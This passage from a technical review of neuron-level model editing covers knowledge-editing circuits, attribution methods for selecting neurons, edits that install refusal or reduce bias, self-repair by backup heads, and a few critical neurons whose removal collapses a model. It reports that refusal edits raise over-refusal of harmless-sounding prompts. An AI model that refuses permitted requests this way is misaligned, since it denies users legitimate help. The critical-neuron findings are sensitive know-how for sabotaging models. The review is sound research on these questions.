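MCircKE had the highest accuracy on multi-step questions for all three models, although CaKE had slightly better recall of the edited fact. MCircKE's lead over CaKE on these questions shrank from 15.5 points on GPT-2 Large to 8.5 on GPT-2 XL and 2.9 on GPT-J, so it may not help much on larger models. On GPT-2 Large, adding CaKE's examples to MCircKE's training raised recall of the edited fact to 73.2% but lowered multi-step accuracy to 47.3%.

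A separate test on 1,000 of the cases in GPT-2 Large varied which parts of the model to train.

| Parts trained | Edited fact | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The selected circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| The whole model | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| All feed-forward layers | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| An equal number of random connections | 26.4% | 15.1% |

Training only the feed-forward layers taught the model many of the new facts, but not how to use them in longer questions. This is consistent with attention playing a large part in combining facts, and suggests a limit on edits that change only feed-forward neurons. With a circuit of 100 to 300 connections, the model still recalled about 62% of the edited facts but answered only about 25% of the four-step questions correctly. Larger circuits did better, but the gains levelled off beyond about 2,000 connections.

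The random control is useful, but it doesn't show that averaging gradients was necessary. Testing that would require comparisons with circuits chosen by a single gradient and with random circuits that have the same mix of layers and component types. It would also help to test a single circuit for all facts, because the circuits for 200 different facts overlapped much more than random sets would. Some of the benefit could come from training components that the model uses for any multi-step question.

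The method trains only on the edited fact, but it chooses the circuit using the chain of facts supplied with each test case. Someone updating a model in practice may not have this advantage, because they usually can't know which chains of reasoning its users will need.

MCircKE's edits changed scores on two general benchmarks by no more than 0.24 percentage points. These benchmarks would show broad damage, but they barely test whether an edit affects closely related facts, where Meng and colleagues found that most methods fail. Zhao, He and colleagues made one edit at a time and leave open whether thousands of successive edits would interfere with one another, especially where the circuits share attention heads.

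## Selecting and editing neurons behind refusal, bias and task skill

Refusals, stereotypes and skill at a task have no single answer like "Dublin", so the target for integrated gradients has to combine several outputs. A bigger problem is that many neurons help produce any reply, whatever its content. On a harmful prompt, they can easily score higher than the few neurons that respond to the harm.

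### Subtracting what all prompts share

Contrastive scoring deals with this by using pairs of prompts that differ only in the property being studied, such as a request for how to break into a house and one for how to protect a house from burglars. Suppose a neuron that responds to questions about houses scores 0.50 on the harmful prompt and 0.48 on the harmless one, while a neuron that responds to criminal intent scores 0.12 and 0.01. The house neuron ranks higher on the harmful prompt alone, but subtracting the harmless score from the harmful one leaves it with 0.02 and the criminal-intent neuron with 0.11.

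Each prompt has its own path, and the subtraction comes afterwards. The two prompts therefore don't have to match token by token, as they would if one prompt's activations were the baseline for the other.

Eswar and colleagues use contrastive scores to find neuron rows that they can zero to make a model refuse more harmful requests. Their target is the average logit of tokens that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average logit of tokens that open a compliant reply, such as "Sure". (That is the version in their algorithm. Their text takes the largest logit in each group instead.) The procedure has four steps:

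1. Score every row on 64 harmful prompts and 64 matched harmless ones.
2. Keep only the negative scores, which belong to rows that push towards compliance, and average their sizes separately for the two groups of prompts.
3. Within each layer, convert these averages to percentile ranks between 0 and 1.
4. Subtract each row's rank on harmless prompts from its rank on harmful prompts.

Ranking rows within each layer stops a layer with large scores from dominating the selection. But it discards the sizes of the scores, so in a layer where most rows score about the same, a tiny difference in score can change a row's rank a lot.

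A row can have a high contrast and still be essential for ordinary text. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty:

selection score = contrast − λ × language rank

The language rank is the row's percentile rank for importance in predicting the next token of Wikipedia text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose row A has a contrast of 0.65 and a language rank of 0.9, while row B has a contrast of 0.55 and a language rank of 0.2. With λ = 0.5, row A scores 0.20 and row B scores 0.45, so the edit zeroes row B first.

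In one test on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the researchers zeroed 2% of the rows to make the model refuse hateful requests more often. Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered its perplexity from 21 to 13 and raised its refusal rate from 0.704 to 0.814.

### Which rows can a model do without?

Before studying refusal, Eswar and colleagues tested whether selectors can identify the rows that matter for language in general. They compared seven selectors on five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each selector ranked all of a model's neuron rows, including those in attention layers. The researchers then zeroed between 5% and 90% of the rows, starting from either the bottom or the top of the ranking, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

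The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B with 30% of rows zeroed. The unedited model has a perplexity of 10.6. Stability is the rank correlation between a selector's scores from 8 text samples and its scores from 128.

| Selector | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows | Perplexity without the highest-ranked rows | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | – |
| Average size of the weights | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | – |
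| Wanda (size of the weights times size of the inputs) | 360,083 | 976,078 | 0.9998 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 0.994 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 830 | 8,320,000 | 0.913 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 97.8 | 1,400,000 | 0.965 |
| Average rank from the last two | 66.1 | 1,540,000 | 0.945 |

Zeroing the rows that mean activation ranked as least important left LLaMA 3 with a higher perplexity than if it had given each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Mean activation's ranking hardly changed with the sample of text, so someone who checked only for stability would have preferred it to integrated gradients. Wanda was even more stable and did even worse, though it was designed to remove individual weights, not whole rows.

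Zeroing the 10% of rows that integrated gradients ranked lowest also reduced the model's average accuracy on eight standard tasks, from 0.671 to about 0.58. Zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% reduced it to 0.383, where a completely broken model gets about 0.28.

The researchers showed where the advantage comes from with a layer-matched control, which took the same number of rows from each layer as a given method but chose them at random.

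| | Chosen rows | Random rows, same number per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 97.8 | 1,301 |
| Integrated gradients, Qwen3-8B | 229 | 3,239 |
| Relevance propagation, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 830 | 459 |
| Relevance propagation, Qwen3-8B | 724 | 649 |

Most of the improvement over purely random selection (a perplexity of 762,286 on LLaMA) comes from knowing which layers can spare rows. Choosing rows within each layer by integrated gradients reduced perplexity by another factor of about 13, while choosing them by relevance propagation did slightly worse than choosing at random. The paper doesn't point this out because it compares both controls only with the averaged ranking.

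Combining the two methods helped. When the researchers zeroed only the rows that both methods ranked in their lowest 30%, LLaMA's perplexity was 10.7, almost the same as before the edit. Judging by the reported overlaps, these were only about 20% of all rows, but zeroing 20% with integrated gradients alone gave a perplexity of 39.0.

Integrated gradients did better than relevance propagation on the three larger models and worse on the two smallest. The audit did not test gradient times activation or any other score from a single ordinary gradient, so it doesn't show whether the 16 steps were necessary.

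### Installing refusal by zeroing rows

Eswar and colleagues tested refusal in four instruction-tuned models on five categories of harmful request: hate, crime, adult content, medical advice and legal advice. They tested each edit on 500 harmful prompts and 500 matched harmless ones, using a classifier to judge whether each reply was a refusal. For each model, selector and category, they tried at least 36 settings of λ and the share of rows. Among the settings that kept refusals of harmless prompts at or below 10% and perplexity below 100, they reported the one with the most refusals of harmful prompts. They seem to have chosen these settings using the same test prompts, which would make the reported rates a little too high.

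The table gives results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, with hate first and crime second. Before the edits, the model refused 49% of the hateful requests and about 30% of prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and correctly answered 51% of a set of school math problems.

| Selector | Rows zeroed | Harmful prompts refused | Matched harmless prompts refused | Harmless but harmful-sounding prompts refused | Loss in mathematics accuracy |
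|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.02 / 0.08 | 0.81 / 0.66 | 0.27 / 0.34 |
| Relevance propagation | 2% / 2% | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.22 / 0.32 |
| Average rank from both | 1% / 2% | 0.85 / 0.95 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Mean activation | 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.38 / 0.21 |
| Random | 1% / 0.5% | 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.43 / 0.50 |

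Editing the neurons chosen by the attribution methods raised refusal of harmful requests to between 0.82 and 0.95, and the edited models still answered nearly all the matched harmless prompts. When mean activation was used to choose the neurons, the edited model refused far less often than before.

But the matched harmless prompts were an easy test. On the harder benchmark of prompts that only sound harmful, the refusal rate rose from 0.30 to between 0.57 and 0.88 across the five categories, which would make the model worse for many users.

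The hate and crime edits also caused a large loss in mathematics. The model solved between 17% and 29% of the problems instead of 51%, even though its perplexity was still about 13. Choosing rows at random or by mean activation led to losses of 0.21 to 0.50, so the damage seems to come from zeroing thousands of rows rather than from the refusals themselves. Even the smallest of these edits, at 0.5%, zeroes about 6,900 rows.

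Medical and legal requests were harder. Relevance propagation needed 10% of the rows, which raised perplexity to 40–50 and left the model unable to solve any of the mathematics problems. Eswar and colleagues attribute this damage to the number of rows these categories require, not to the selector. However, integrated gradients needed only 1% of the rows and kept perplexity at 13, with refusal rates of 0.58 for medical requests and 0.54 for legal ones. Mathematics scores still fell by 0.33 and 0.45, respectively.

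Integrated gradients achieved more refusals than the other attribution method in nine of ten cases on the two small LLaMA models, and in five of ten on the two models with 8 billion parameters. The two methods chose mostly different rows. Of the rows in either method's top 1%, only 3–6% were in both, compared with about 0.5% expected by chance. Since both edits worked, different sets of rows can produce refusal, and a high score doesn't identify a unique group of refusal rows.

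Refusal is only mildly concentrated in the feed-forward layers, although Eswar and colleagues describe it as concentrated there. Their evidence is that 77.6% of relevance propagation's top rows on LLaMA-3.1-8B were in gate or up projections, but these projections contain two-thirds of all the rows in that model.

To check whether the exact rows mattered, the researchers again zeroed random rows, matching the number of selected rows in each layer. Refusal rates were 0.27 for hate and 0.26 for crime, compared with 0.81 and 0.93 when they zeroed the selected rows. They ran this control only for relevance propagation on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The result can't be assumed to hold for integrated gradients, because its selected rows were more often in early layers, while those from relevance propagation were more often in late ones.

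The control is also flawed because its random rows include some that the model needs for ordinary text, while the language penalty steers the real edit away from such rows. A model that can no longer write sensible sentences won't refuse anything. This could explain much of the gap for medical requests, where zeroing 10% of the rows at random gave a refusal rate of 0.003. Random rows with language ranks similar to those of the edited rows would have been a fairer comparison.

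The edited models may also have learned only to open their replies with typical refusal phrases, which could be enough to pass the test because both the target and the classifier respond to those phrases. Eswar and colleagues argue against this using SorryBench, a separate benchmark, where integrated gradients led to refusal rates of 0.80 on hate and 0.76 on crime. But random rows reached 0.78 and 0.84 on the same prompts, so this benchmark provides little evidence that the selected rows are special.

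### Training selected weights instead

Zeroing a row removes all of its effects, including any useful ones on other prompts. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, adjust the selected weights by training instead. Two of these three authors also worked on the audit.

They choose the weights with EAP-IG, which averages gradients between a harmless prompt and its harmful counterpart. The target compares the model's next-token probabilities p with two reference distributions, one from refusals and one from compliant replies:

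J = KL(p_refuse ‖ p) − KL(p_comply ‖ p)

KL measures how far p is from a reference distribution. As printed, J falls when the model moves towards refusal, although the paper describes it as rising. This doesn't affect the selection, which uses the absolute values of the scores. In each feed-forward layer, the method keeps the highest-scoring channels of the last matrix.

It then trains two copies of the model on harmful prompts, changing only the selected weights. One copy learns to refuse and the other learns to comply. The edit adds a multiple of the difference between their weights to the original model:

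new θ = θ + α(θ_refuse − θ_comply)

This applies contrastive scoring to training. The subtraction cancels whatever both copies learn, such as the general style of the training replies. The edit usually changes less than 5% of the model's weights.

The researchers tested six models on five categories of harm and compared the edit with three others. Activation steering adds a refusal vector to the residual stream on every prompt, and conditional steering adds it only when a prompt seems harmful. Weight steering uses the same subtraction as above without restricting it to a circuit. These are averages over all 30 combinations of model and category:

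| Edit | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 1% |
| Activation steering | 73% | 43% |
| Conditional steering | 60% | 10% |
| Weight steering, all weights | 64% | 14% |
| Weight steering, selected circuit | 62% | 4% |

Restricting the edit to a circuit kept nearly all of the effect and avoided more than two-thirds of the unwanted refusals. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, for example, with or without this restriction, weight steering made the model refuse about 80% of requests for help with crime, but the restriction cut refusals of harmless prompts from 37.4% to 1.8%. With the circuit edit, refusal rates varied widely by category, ranging from 24% to 53% for legal requests and from 75% to 93% for crime.

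To test the selection, Kasliwal and colleagues trained the lowest-scoring channels instead of the highest-scoring ones. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Category | Gemma 3 4B, highest-scoring | Gemma 3 4B, lowest-scoring | LLaMA-3.2-3B, highest-scoring | LLaMA-3.2-3B, lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.2 / 1.2 | 91.0 / 12.8 | 80.4 / 1.8 | 91.2 / 23.8 |
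| Hate | 86.4 / 1.0 | 89.2 / 1.6 | 79.2 / 1.0 | 59.0 / 1.2 |
| Health | 47.2 / 1.0 | 82.8 / 36.4 | 34.4 / 3.4 | 21.0 / 1.3 |
| Legal | 24.4 / 2.8 | 82.0 / 37.6 | 27.8 / 4.8 | 7.6 / 0.2 |
| Sexual | 93.8 / 4.6 | 84.6 / 15.4 | 52.0 / 6.2 | 12.8 / 1.0 |

The researchers conclude that editing the lowest-scoring channels either destroys the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts or fails to produce refusals. Most of the table fits this conclusion, but for hate on Gemma, the lowest-scoring channels worked about as well as the highest-scoring ones, and for crime on LLaMA they produced more refusals of harmful prompts. Training can therefore teach a model to refuse through low-scoring channels. Choosing channels by score mainly makes the edit more selective, and even that benefit varies by model and category. A random set of channels would have been a useful third comparison.

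The edits did much less damage than zeroing rows. On the two models tested for this, accuracy fell by at most 3.0 percentage points in mathematics, and in general knowledge by at most 0.9 points on Gemma and 6.0 on LLaMA. The harmless prompts were ordinary ones, though, so we can't tell from these results how the edits affect responses to prompts that merely sound harmful, where the row-zeroing edits did badly.

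The edits also affected refusals outside the categories they targeted. On a small set of SorryBench requests about legal matters, the crime edit raised Gemma's refusal rate from 20% to 80%. Kasliwal and colleagues count this as a benefit, but someone who wants a model to refuse help with crime and still discuss the law might not.

### Bias as a gap between two probabilities

A bias is already a comparison between two outputs, so it's possible to build the contrast into the target and use a single prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, introduced a method of this kind called integrated gap gradients. On a prompt such as "The gender of this lonely person is __", the target is the gap between the probabilities of the words for two groups:

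F = |P(female) − P(male)|

The scoring otherwise follows Dai and colleagues. A neuron that raises both probabilities by 0.2 gets a high score for either word separately, but 0 for the gap between the two probabilities.

Because the score uses the absolute value of the gap, it can miss a neuron that reverses which gender is more likely. Suppose that, as a neuron's activation rises from 0 to its actual value, P(female) rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and P(male) falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The absolute gap is 0.1 at both ends, so the score is 0. Without the absolute value, the score would be 0.2.

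Liu and colleagues built 193,800 prompts from 17 templates, nine kinds of bias and 600 adjectives. In BERT, Dai and colleagues' threshold of 0.2 times the highest score selected an average of 1.09 neurons for gender, 14.57 for ethnicity, and fewer than four for each other kind of bias. In one test on gender and negative adjectives, silencing the selected neurons narrowed the gap by 23%, and doubling their activations widened it by 29%. An equal number of random neurons had little effect.

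The most useful comparison was with ordinary integrated gradients, which was applied to each group's word separately before the two sets of neurons were combined. StereoSet, the benchmark used to test the edits, measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an anti-stereotyped one (ideally 50%) and how often it prefers a meaningful sentence to an unrelated one (ideally 100%).

| Neurons silenced | BERT: stereotype / meaningful | RoBERTa: stereotype / meaningful |
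|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 / 87.3 | 62.5 / 91.7 |
| High scores for either group's word | 51.0 / 31.5 | 53.8 / 30.6 |
| High scores for the gap | 52.8 / 86.6 | 57.4 / 91.4 |

Silencing the neurons for either word came closest to removing the preference for stereotypes, but the model then chose the unrelated sentence more than two-thirds of the time. Silencing the neurons chosen by the gap removed between 40% and 60% of the excess preference for stereotypes and had almost no effect on how often the model chose meaningful sentences. Some of this difference could be because combining two sets probably silences more neurons.

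The same study found that FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa retrained to reduce bias, had almost as many bias neurons as the original (an average of 10.06, compared with 10.35), but a larger share of them were in the first two layers (26.0%, compared with 2.9%). The similar totals are less surprising given that the threshold is a fraction of the highest score, so even a model with very little bias will have some neurons above it.

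Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, applied the method, without the absolute value, to three newer models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They compared it with an activation-based selector, which picks neurons active mainly on text with one kind of bias. They scored neurons on pairs of stereotyped and less stereotyped sentences, then tested the edits on questions in a different format, which makes it harder for an edit to succeed by matching the wording of the scoring sentences.

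Each test question describes two people without giving enough information to answer, so the correct reply is "unknown". The bias score is

s = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1)

where the share counts only answers other than "unknown". If a model correctly says "unknown" 40% of the time and gives the stereotyped answer in 80% of the remaining cases, its bias score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

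| Neurons silenced | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Chosen by activation | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Chosen by integrated gap gradients | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

Integrated gap gradients did better on all three models, with reductions of 22% to 85%. But a model that picked answers at random would have a bias score of 0, because it would choose stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers equally often. The fall to 0.07 on Llama is hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy. The main comparison also doesn't test silencing randomly chosen neurons, which would show how much of the reduction comes from silencing neurons of any kind.

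### Removing a cue that a classifier should ignore

Bias can also enter a classifier through a misleading cue in its training data. A classifier that predicts professions from biographies, for example, may learn to rely on gender. Marks, Rager and colleagues remove such cues with a method called SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). SHIFT finds the sparse-autoencoder features that produce the classifier's output. A person then judges which ones are irrelevant to the task, and SHIFT ablates those. The method uses autoencoder features instead of neurons because a person needs to know what a unit responds to in order to judge its relevance.

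A fair comparison between features and neurons has to leave out human judgement. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes such a comparison for the biographies. It ranks units by how much they contribute to the classifier's ability to predict gender, on data in which gender and profession are balanced, and ablates between 1 and 200 of them. The same procedure works for features and neurons, and it ablates neurons by setting them to their average activations.

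According to *Decoding Dark Matter*, ablating autoencoder features reduced the classifier's dependence on gender more effectively than baseline methods, and features from an autoencoder specialised for rare concepts did better still. This may not remain a reason to prefer autoencoder features over neurons. In Arora and colleagues' later experiments, a better score made neuron circuits as small as autoencoder circuits, so the choice of score can matter as much as the choice of unit. However, a small circuit does not necessarily separate gender from profession.

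The balanced data also limit the comparison's practical relevance, because anyone who has such data could retrain the classifier on them. SHIFT is most useful to someone who lacks balanced data and has to rely on interpreting the features. Marks and colleagues consider neurons unsuitable for that task.

### Neurons that help with a task and neurons that hinder it

Most of these methods look for neurons that cause a behaviour. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* also looks for neurons that work against it. Its method, NeuronLLM, covers four multiple-choice tasks: recognising types of names, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and common-sense reasoning. Its target, the probability of the correct letter among the four options, did best in the earlier comparison of targets.

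The method uses five questions per task and, for each question, adds up a neuron's scores over three orders of the options. Suppose a neuron simply favours the letter "B", scoring +0.3 when B is correct and −0.1 when B is wrong. If the correct answer took each of the four positions once, the scores would add up to 0. With only three orders, they add up to +0.1 if B is correct in one of them and −0.3 if it never is, so the neuron could still look helpful on one question and harmful on another.

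A further step removes many neurons like this. For each question, the method lists the neurons with the highest and lowest totals. It discards any neuron that is in the top list for one question and the bottom list for another, then sums the scores of the rest over the five questions. It selects the neurons with the highest sums as helpful and those with the lowest as harmful.

To improve performance, the researchers double the helpful neurons' activations and silence the harmful ones. The accuracy losses reported earlier come from the opposite edit. Those losses show that editing a small set of neurons can disrupt a task, but they are weaker evidence that the neurons are specific to the task, because general damage would also lower accuracy. Five questions are also a small sample for identifying the neurons behind a skill as broad as common-sense reasoning.

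### How much of the model each edit changes

The edits differ enormously in size.

| Study | What the method scores | What the edit changes | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, BERT | Neurons, by the gap between two groups' probabilities | About 1 to 15 neurons for each kind of bias | At most 0.04% of neurons |
| *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Llama 2 7B | Neurons, by the probability of the correct letter | 100 neurons | 0.03% of neurons |
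| Eswar and colleagues, LLaMA-3.1-8B, hate and crime | Neuron rows, by the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts | About 6,900 to 27,500 rows | 0.5% to 2% of rows |
| Kasliwal and colleagues, six models | Channels of feed-forward layers, by the effect of moving from a harmless prompt to a harmful one | The weights of the selected channels | Usually under 5% of weights |

We can't tell whether the smallest edits are the safest, because the researchers tested for different kinds of damage. Liu and colleagues checked whether the model still preferred meaningful sentences to unrelated ones after their bias edits. Eswar and colleagues' hate and crime edits also barely affected perplexity, another general measure, yet the model lost around half of its accuracy in mathematics. The bias edits change far fewer neurons and may well do less harm, but we can't establish that from a language score.

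The size of an edit is also a poor guide to the damage it does when one edit deletes weights and another adjusts them. Kasliwal and colleagues changed a larger share of their model than Eswar and colleagues did, but accuracy in mathematics fell by at most 3 points, compared with 22 to 34 in Eswar and colleagues' study. These figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models and problem formats. Testing both zeroing and training on the same rows of the same model would show how much of the damage comes from the type of edit and how much from the choice of rows.

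## Why other behaviours change too, and how to test an edit

Zeroing rows to make a model refuse also made it worse at mathematics, and many edits meant to erase a fact did not remove the answer. Attribution scores do little to predict either problem, because they are computed on the unedited model using only the scoring prompts. An edit to the weights also applies to every other prompt, and it changes what later layers compute.

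### Neurons with more than one role

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, measured how many units a model uses for several concepts at once. They used coordinates of the residual stream as units, instead of feed-forward neurons, and ranked them by activation. In GPT-2, the top 30% of coordinates for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 30%.

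A shared coordinate can still take different values for different concepts. The researchers found that a coordinate's values for each class of text roughly follow a bell curve, and that the curves for different classes often overlap little in the highest-ranked coordinates. They therefore set a coordinate to 0 only when its value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for the target class. For example, if a coordinate has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on sports news, the edit applies only between 2 and 4. If a business story gives the same coordinate a value of 6, the edit leaves that value unchanged.

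The table compares this edit with setting the same coordinates to 0 on all text. The researchers edited half the coordinates in GPT-2's next-to-last layer and 30% of those in Llama's. Each cell gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, first for the class they wanted the model to stop recognising and then for the other classes.

| Model and texts | Set to 0 everywhere | Set to 0 within the range |
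|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 / 15.5 | 84.9 / 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia articles | 81.0 / 15.4 | 78.2 / 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, news | 93.4 / 66.0 | 93.5 / 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, encyclopedia articles | 99.2 / 91.2 | 98.6 / 66.3 |

The range-based edit removed the target class almost as well and did less damage to other behaviour. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to about 8, compared with about 12 when the coordinates were 0 everywhere. But the other classes still lost 48 to 66 points in Llama, so the edit was far from selective there. The main comparison also does not include randomly placed ranges, which would show how much of the benefit comes just from changing fewer values.

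The same idea could work for feed-forward neurons chosen by integrated gradients, but it would need a hook, because zeroing a row or a value slot affects every activation alike. It also has a sharp cutoff, so in the example a value of 3.99 becomes 0 while a value of 4.01 is unchanged. Haider and colleagues tried a gentler version that varies how strongly it suppresses a value with the distance from the mean, and it raised perplexity by only 0.41 to 0.61.

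### When later layers compensate

An edit can also change less than expected from its scores. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might teach a network to cope with losses. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect, usually called self-repair, for single attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer). It occurs in models of various sizes and families, but the repair is imperfect.

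*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The model relies mainly on three attention heads to produce "Mary". Ablating all three changes the difference between the two names' logits, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

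A small network shows why attribution scores can miss a backup. Let h₁ = 1, let a neuron in a later layer compute h₂ = ReLU(1 − h₁), and let the output be F = h₁ + h₂. The second neuron is inactive, so it scores 0 with a baseline of zero. Lowering h₁ raises h₂ by the same amount, so the gradient for h₁ is 0 all along the path and h₁ scores 0 too. Ablating either neuron leaves F at 1, but ablating both takes it to 0. The layer path revealed both neurons in the earlier example F = min(h₁ + h₂, 1), but it doesn't here because the backup only becomes active when h₁ falls.

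Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores identify the eight backup heads, using AUROC (0.5 is chance). EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path, reached 0.581, single ablation 0.603 and attribution patching 0.650. Their own method, which ranks heads by how much their ablation effect grows once the three main heads are removed, reached 0.941. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage they caused, the method's AUROC fell to 0.40. The backup heads therefore compensate for those three heads specifically, not for just any damage.

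The newest measurements on single neurons suggest that some compensation isn't a response at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their values on a statement towards their values on its opposite. At each step, they measured how much each of 81 later units, including neurons and parts of attention heads, contributed to the correct answer. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

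contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the unedited model, 0 when the main neurons are halfway between their two values, and −1 when they have the values they take for the opposite statement. The constant *own* is the unit's contribution at the halfway point, and γ is its response to the main neurons. γ was negative in 52 of the 68 units.

Suppose a unit has own = −1 and γ = −1.5. In the unedited model it contributes −2.5, which counts against the answer. When an editor removes the main neurons' signal, λ falls to 0 and the unit's contribution rises to −1. The unit still follows the same rule, but the answer regains 1.5 of what it lost, which looks like a repair.

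Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because the units' output favours or suppresses words about truth, so the proportion with a negative γ may be different for other units. They also studied only one task and found that the line flattens beyond λ = −1. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* supports part of their account with evidence from another model.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) identifies heads in GPT-2 XL that normally suppress the correct answer by 0.41 logits, about 9% of its lead. Ablating the ten highest-ranked retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, weakens this suppression by 0.32 logits. The study measures extra contributions from other components separately, so reduced suppression and extra contributions may both compensate for the ablation.

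An editor can use a signed score to find a unit that already opposes the answer, because that unit has a negative effect in the unedited model. A silent backup has no such effect, so the editor has to score the model again after the edit to find it.

Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting a neuron to 0 does more than remove its signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. The neutral value is 3, and 0 is well below even the value for "false", so zeroing the neuron pushes the model towards "false" on both statements. Setting it to 3 would remove the distinction without favouring either answer.

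### A few neurons that everything depends on

Some edits damage every ability at once. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose loss ruins a model. They added random noise to the word vectors of a short text 100 times and ranked neurons by their average change in activation. They then silenced the neurons in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

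This took between 3 and 45 neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-72B, silencing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.2 to about 22,400 and reduced the model's scores on seven benchmarks to 0. The researchers count the outputs of each projection as neurons, and most of the critical ones were down-projection outputs, which this report calls neuron rows.

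In two of the smaller models, they also silenced every combination of the four critical neurons. The table gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Critical neurons silenced | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Testing these neurons one at a time would give an editor no reason to avoid them. Even an edit that silences three of them might pass a quick check, but silencing a fourth would destroy the model.

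Ranking neurons by the size of their gradient didn't find the critical sets. In three models with about 70 billion parameters, silencing up to 1,000 neurons chosen this way raised perplexity only modestly. This ranking ignores how much each neuron's activation changes when it is silenced, so we can't infer from the result how well integrated gradients would do. Qin and colleagues argue that the critical neurons aren't numerical outliers, because the collapse was almost identical at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors, but the neurons could still have unusually large activations. If so, setting them to their averages might do much less harm than setting them to 0.

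### Effects that differ and interact

Neurons with high scores can also need different treatment. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) add fixed amounts to a few activations in the outputs of attention heads to make a model perform a task, such as translating English words into French, without any examples in the prompt. To predict a neuron's effect, they take the difference between its average activation on prompts with ten examples and on prompts with none, then multiply it by a gradient. They compute the gradient in a simplified network, much as RelP does.

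Tests on the translation task in Llama 3.2 3B used neurons drawn from the 16 with the highest predicted effects, and some of these neurons lowered the logit of the correct French word. The logit didn't change in proportion to the strength of the edit, and the best strength varied from neuron to neuron. Pairs of neurons in different layers also interacted, so the best strength for one neuron alone wasn't always best when another was edited too.

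The Distributed Sparse Interventions method therefore recalculates the predicted effects as it goes, adjusting both which neurons it changes and how strongly it changes each one. The alternative is to choose the neurons once and scale all the changes by a single factor. The table gives the average accuracy with 64 neurons over the six tasks in each group.

| Model and tasks | No edit | Chosen once, ordinary gradient | Chosen once, modified gradient | Adjusted repeatedly |
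|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, answer not in the prompt | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3 8B, answer not in the prompt | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B, answer not in the prompt | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, answer in the prompt | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3 8B, answer in the prompt | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B, answer in the prompt | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

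The modified gradient helped in only three of the six rows, while repeated adjustment added 14 to 34 percentage points in every row. Repeated adjustment changes both the neurons and their strengths, so we can't tell which change matters more. The experiment didn't include integrated gradients, but any method that scores neurons once and edits them all equally has the same difficulty.

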